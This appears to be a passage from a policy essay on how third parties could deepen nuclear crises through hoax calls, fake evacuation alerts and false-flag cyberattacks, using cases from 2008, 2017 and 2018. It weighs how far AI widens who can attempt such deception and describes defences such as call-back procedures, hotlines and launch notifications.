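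A telephone call to the real minister exposed the hoax. The Stimson Center, which interviewed American officials, recounts that the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, couldn't reach Mukherjee at first and began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When she got through, he denied making the earlier call and asked whether he would be in Calcutta if he were preparing for war. Tension had eased by late Saturday, about 24 hours after the hoax.

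The accounts agree that Zardari received a threatening call and that Pakistan took it seriously, but they differ on where it came from. Mukherjee (2008) confirmed in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee on the hoax telephone* that friendly countries had told India about the call, and RFE/RL reported that a diplomat told Reuters the newspaper's story was true. Pakistan's information minister insisted that officials had verified the call under an established procedure (Dawn (2008)). Some Pakistani officials suspected India's foreign ministry because the caller ID showed a Delhi number.

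A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a Pakistani militant using a smuggled mobile phone in Hyderabad jail. Its unnamed investigators explained the Delhi number by saying that Sheikh had first rung Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari, and that the ministry had then made its own call to check. The explanation fits, but Sheikh's guilt is less certain than the hoax itself. The army's spokesman did not believe Dawn's claim that Sheikh had also reached the army chief, and The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* places Sheikh in a Karachi prison instead.

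If the investigators were right, one prisoner tried to deceive several governments by phone within hours. Mukherjee's office started checking the call and told him the minister would ring back. American staff screened out similar calls to the White House and the State Department. The deception succeeded in Islamabad, where officials had skipped this kind of check.

This is the closest known precedent, since the two states had nuclear weapons, a crisis was under way and the caller may not have belonged to any government. But the caller faked one person's identity, not sensor data, and none of these accounts reports that either country readied nuclear weapons. Officials also had a day to sort it out, whereas a false missile warning would have left them minutes.

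### The evacuation messages in South Korea, September 2017

On 21 September 2017, US military families and civilian staff in South Korea received fake text and social media messages telling them to leave the peninsula. Army Times' *US Forces Korea evacuation message is fake* (2017) describes one labelled "USFK Official Alert", using the initials of US Forces Korea, the American command there. North Korea had tested its largest nuclear device less than three weeks earlier, and the American and North Korean leaders were trading threats.

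The command learned of the messages from people who had received them. It denied on Facebook that it had sent them, and told families to confirm any evacuation order with their service member and their unit's evacuation representative. Stars and Stripes' *US Forces Korea warns of fake evacuation messages* adds that the command asked recipients to call army counter-intelligence. At the time, the command didn't know who was responsible or how many people the messages had reached, according to Reuters' *U.S. army probes fake evacuation orders sent to U.S. military, families*.

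The fake evacuation messages matter to nuclear risk because North Korea might have read them as preparation for an American attack. Nautilus Institute's *US Forces Korea* (2018) explains that an evacuation is a possible sign that the United States intends to use force. If thousands of families had headed for the airports, North Korean observers would have seen a real evacuation, even though no American commander had ordered it.

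But no evacuation took place, and none of these accounts describes a North Korean reaction. Péczeli uses the case as an example of what non-state groups could do, which goes beyond the evidence, because the sender could equally have been a government or a prankster. The messages show that someone could imitate an official alert, but they don't show that anyone wanted a war.

### False clues at the 2018 Winter Olympics

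On 9 February 2018, malicious software disrupted the organisers' computer network during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The official website and the stadium's Wi-Fi failed, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Analysts soon found similarities between the software and the work of North Korean and Chinese hackers.

Programming tools can leave a record in the programs they build, and the record in this one seemed to be especially strong evidence because it matched earlier malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky compared the record with the rest of the program and found that it described tools the attackers had not used. They concluded in March 2018 that somebody had planted it. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and the British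 government said the Russians had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

A hypothetical example shows why a planted clue can be so persuasive. Suppose investigators think there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival carried out an attack, and then find a clue pointing to that rival. They estimate that the rival would carelessly leave such a clue in 10 per cent of its attacks.

| Starting belief that the rival did it | How often another attacker would leave the clue | Belief after finding it |
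|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1%, by coincidence | 98% |
| 80% | 50%, on purpose | 44% |
| 95%, in a crisis | 50%, on purpose | 79% |

If false flags are common, an obvious clue pointing to a rival should make investigators less sure of the rival's guilt. In a crisis, though, they may already suspect the rival so strongly that it remains the main suspect even when they know the clue is unreliable.

The Olympic attack is good evidence that a state will frame other states, including a nuclear-armed one. It touched no military system, and the false clues were most likely meant to hide the culprit. Russia had a grievance because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the national flag over doping. Exposing the planted record took about a month, which was quick for this kind of investigation but would be far too slow during a missile warning.

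### Making a crisis worse

In the NTI interview, Futter accepts that outsiders might hack into a nuclear system and cause a launch, but thinks it is easier and more likely for them to start or deepen a crisis, or to bring about nuclear use by mistake. These cases support his view. To cause a launch directly, an outsider must defeat the authentication and locks that protect military orders, but to worsen a crisis they only have to persuade a few worried people, who then use their own genuine authority.

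*Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016) describes a 2013 Israeli war game in which a regional conflict involving cyberattacks brought the United States and Russia to the brink of war. A war game can show how a war might start but not how likely it is. The paper also mentions that in July 2014 hackers broke into the Israeli military's Twitter account and announced that rockets had hit the Dimona nuclear site. Such incidents are easy to find because they happen in public, while governments would probably keep quiet about an attempt to enter NC3. The public record may therefore exaggerate how strongly outsiders prefer the easier method of planting false reports.

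A third party that deepens a crisis is still far from causing a nuclear war. In 2016, a false news report said that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious. A launch would have required many more decisions after the minister's tweet, each with a chance to check the report.

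### Whether AI widens the group

More capable AI helps such a plot most with fake voices, pictures and documents, which used to take skill and are now cheap to make. Yet the 2008 caller apparently managed without it. Mukherjee said he had last spoken to Zardari in May of that year, so the president may not have known his voice well enough to notice an impostor. A better imitation adds little if staff skip the checks, and doesn't help at all if they ring back on a known number. AI matters most when an official relies on recognising a colleague's voice.

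AI's effect on intrusion by third parties is harder to judge. Johnson and Krabill predicted in 2020 that AI could let even a low-skilled attacker penetrate an adversary's defences. The tests of 2026 have largely confirmed this for ordinary office networks, but a warning centre is a much harder target because its equipment and staff routines are secret. AI is therefore more likely to help states with modest cyber forces, and perhaps well-funded criminal groups, break into one than to help lone individuals do so.

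AI might also help an attacker imitate another group's code and language, and help investigators spot inconsistencies in the imitation. No public study shows which side gains more.

The number of attempts could matter as much as their quality. If hundreds of people can convincingly fake a threat from a foreign minister, some will do so during a crisis, and officials may grow so used to fakes that they dismiss a genuine message. Governments therefore have a reason to set up ways to authenticate messages before a crisis.

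### Checks that depend on trust

*Call-back procedures* are the cheapest defence. The version Dawn described required staff to take the caller's number, consult the foreign ministry and India's high commission (its embassy), and then ring back on the number given. The last step is weak by itself because a hoaxer will give a number that he answers, so staff should use one they already hold. Even then, a genuine official may give them false information. Three days after the hoax, an Indian official wrongly told American diplomats that Mukherjee had made the call, and corrected this only on 3 December, according to the embassy cables in The Hindu.

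*Authenticated hotlines* give leaders a line that an impostor can't easily join. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and chose written messages over voice to allow time for translation and thought. In a 1971 agreement they also promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. These terms cover a spoofed warning almost exactly. But a hotline authenticates only the speaker, so a leader who already expects an attack may take a denial as part of the deception. As Rice's experience shows, an unanswered call may be even more alarming, so a third party that couldn't forge messages might try to block the line. Regular test messages and a second route reduce that risk.

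*Shared launch notifications* reduce the risk that a state will mistake a real launch for an attack. In a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow committed to give at least 24 hours' notice of each long-range ballistic missile launch, including the launch and impact areas. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests. If a warning screen shows an unannounced launch, staff can ask about it, although the lack of notice doesn't prove an attack. The notice must also reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar crews treated a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile because Norway's advance notice had not reached them. An attacker could also announce a test to disguise a strike, so staff should compare the announced path with what their own sensors detect.

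*Joint technical investigation* can show both governments that neither was responsible. It worked informally after the Olympics because researchers anywhere could examine the malicious software, and a company based in Moscow exposed a false trail leading to North Korea. Evidence from a nuclear warning network would be much harder to share because it could reveal how the network works. The state receiving the records might also suspect that its rival had edited them. The two states could agree in advance on which records to keep, how to seal them against changes and which outside experts may inspect them.

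Péczeli notes that many of today's nuclear rivalries have no risk-reduction measures. A third country can sometimes provide the trust the rivals lack, as the United States did in 2008, when India and Pakistan each expected it to restrain the other. This worked because both governments were still willing to talk to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice.
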